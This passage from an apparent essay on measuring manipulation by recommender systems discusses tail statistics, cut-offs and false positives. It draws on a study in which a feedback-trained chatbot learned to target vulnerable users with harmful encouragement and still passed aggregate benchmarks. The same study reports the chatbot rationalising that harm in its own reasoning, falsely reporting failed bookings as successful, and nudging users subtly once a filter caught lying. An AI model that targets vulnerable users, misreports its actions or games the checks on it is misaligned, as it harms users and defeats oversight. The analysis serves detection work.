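*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests a standard that doesn't depend on what the recommender was trained to exploit. It notes that one can attribute intention to an AI system based on its foreseeable effects, or drop intention and ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence law. Under this standard, a company whose simulation had shown that streak counters make users anxious couldn't defend itself by proving that the counters would have got the most clicks anyway. But good effects can be foreseeable too, so someone must still decide which changes are harmful.

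### Five users among a hundred

Targeting moves each of its five targets 0.50 from where they would have drifted unaided, more than any user moves in the other cases. Because the mean is taken over all users, it is only 0.025, which is the lowest in the table apart from the decoy layout.

Training can produce this kind of targeting without anyone designing it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language-model chatbot on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users discussed problems such as gambling or smoking with the chatbot as if it were a therapist. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged their harmful habits. Each user's background information contained hints of this, for instance that the person was easily convinced.

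Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Even if it did this to every gameable user, 98 per cent of its conversations would be fine. Williams and colleagues found that the exact wording of the hints didn't matter, and that the chatbot still learned to target these users when nothing described them as gullible.

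They also ran standard benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. They conclude that one shouldn't rely blindly on population-level statistics to catch this behaviour. This seems right, but the benchmark scores are only partial evidence for it. The scores often barely changed even when every user was gameable, so part of the problem was that the benchmarks measured something else.

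The experiment studied chatbots, with language models playing the users, and measured ratings within a conversation rather than lasting changes in preferences. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and prefer to reserve "tampering" for deeper changes. Still, recommenders could readily learn the same pattern because they are designed to treat people differently according to their histories. They wouldn't need to plan far ahead, since the chatbot's training covered only one or two turns of conversation.

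Reporting the tail of the distribution makes targeting visible. Among the 5 per cent of users in the example who moved furthest from their unaided path, the mean distance is 0.50 for targeting and 0.20 for both teaching and steering. However, the result depends on which part of the tail is reported. For targeting, the mean among the furthest 10 per cent is only 0.25, and the 90th percentile is 0, so reporting several points in the tail is safer than reporting one.

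The tail also helps when the analyst sees only clicks. Suppose each of the 100 users responds to ten chess items. Targeting raises the expected click rate from 0.50 to 0.525, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. But a user with a click rate of 0.50 clicks all ten items about once in a thousand tries, so the probability that five or more of 100 uninfluenced users do so is less than one in ten million.

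On a platform with a million users, about a thousand would click all ten items by chance, and a hundred targets could go unnoticed among them. The analyst would then need more responses from each user, or a good idea of which users to examine. An analyst who knows which trait makes people vulnerable can calculate the mean separately for people with that trait and find the 0.50. Splitting users by an irrelevant trait, such as whether they prefer tea or coffee, would probably leave a few targets in each half and a small mean in both.

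Neither kind of reporting works if the simulated population contains nobody vulnerable. Giving every user the same preference dynamics rules out targeting. One remedy is to copy each user, change only the trait that might make them vulnerable, and compare what the recommender shows the two versions. Williams and colleagues did something similar when they examined the reasoning the chatbot wrote before replying to gameable and non-gameable versions of the same person.

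That reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so disclosure tests that rely on a system's own account of its influence may be unreliable. A difference between the two copies also needs interpreting, because a good chess app should show beginners and experts different things. Similarly, the users in a tail can be enthusiasts or victims. In the example, computing the gap between clicks and endorsed value for each user, and then reporting the tail of those gaps, would separate the two groups. The gap is 0 for everyone under teaching and 0.50 for the five targets, but computing it requires measuring endorsement, with all the difficulties that involves.

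### Where to put the cut-off

A cut-off of 0.05 on the absolute value of the mean gap would flag steering, holding still and the decoy layout but miss targeting. A cut-off of 0.02 would flag all four, but this works only if the measurements are precise enough. A sensible minimum is the difference between two copies of the same policy run with different random draws, since any lower cut-off would flag differences due to chance alone.

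Using several metrics doesn't remove the need to choose. An analyst who flags every case that exceeds a cut-off on at least one metric will usually flag teaching. Adding metrics also makes false alarms more likely. If five independent metrics each have a 5 per cent chance of flagging a harmless policy, the chance that at least one does so is about 23 per cent.

The right cut-off depends on how common manipulation is and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes to its recommender, of which 20 are manipulative (these figures are also invented).

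| Cut-off | Manipulative changes flagged | Harmless changes flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 14% |
| Very strict | 19 of 20 | 294 of 980 | 6% |

Even under the strict cut-off, about six out of seven flags are false. That may be acceptable if a flag only leads to a review. The 114 reviews catch 16 manipulative changes. Moving to the very strict cut-off catches three more but requires 199 more reviews, or about 66 for each extra catch. The move is justified only if catching one more manipulative change is worth more than 66 reviews.

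False positives do much more harm if a flag automatically blocks the change. Users lose the chess lessons, and the company may start avoiding anything that changes people, even in ways they would welcome. This is a reason to treat a large distance from safe shifts as grounds for investigation, as Carroll and colleagues (2022) do, and to decide about blocking only after someone has looked at the content and asked users about it.

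Missed manipulation can also do more harm than it seems to. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that a single episode of unwanted scrolling may only keep someone from doing the laundry, but that over time the harm can add up to years of mindless scrolling. Five unwanted minutes a day is about 30 hours a year. A cut-off applied to each session separately would miss this, so the analyst should also apply one to the running total.

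Summed over all 100 users, the gap is 20 for steering and 2.5 for targeting, so targeting is an eighth as bad by this measure. But a change of 0.50 in one person may do more damage than changes of 0.05 in ten people. If we square each person's gap before adding, the totals are 4 and 1.25, and targeting is nearly a third as bad. Neither formula is correct in general, because the choice depends on how quickly harm grows as influence on one person increases, which we can't determine from the click data.

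Any cut-off becomes less reliable once the recommender trains against it. In one attempt to make the chatbot safer, Williams and colleagues had another language model rate each conversation's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and removed those that scored above 2 from the training data. Such filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but in some settings the chatbot still learned it from borderline conversations that the filter had classified as harmless.

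In another setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Without a filter, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. With a filter, it stopped lying but nudged users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. A company that uses one metric to train its recommender should therefore check the result with a different metric that has its own cut-off.
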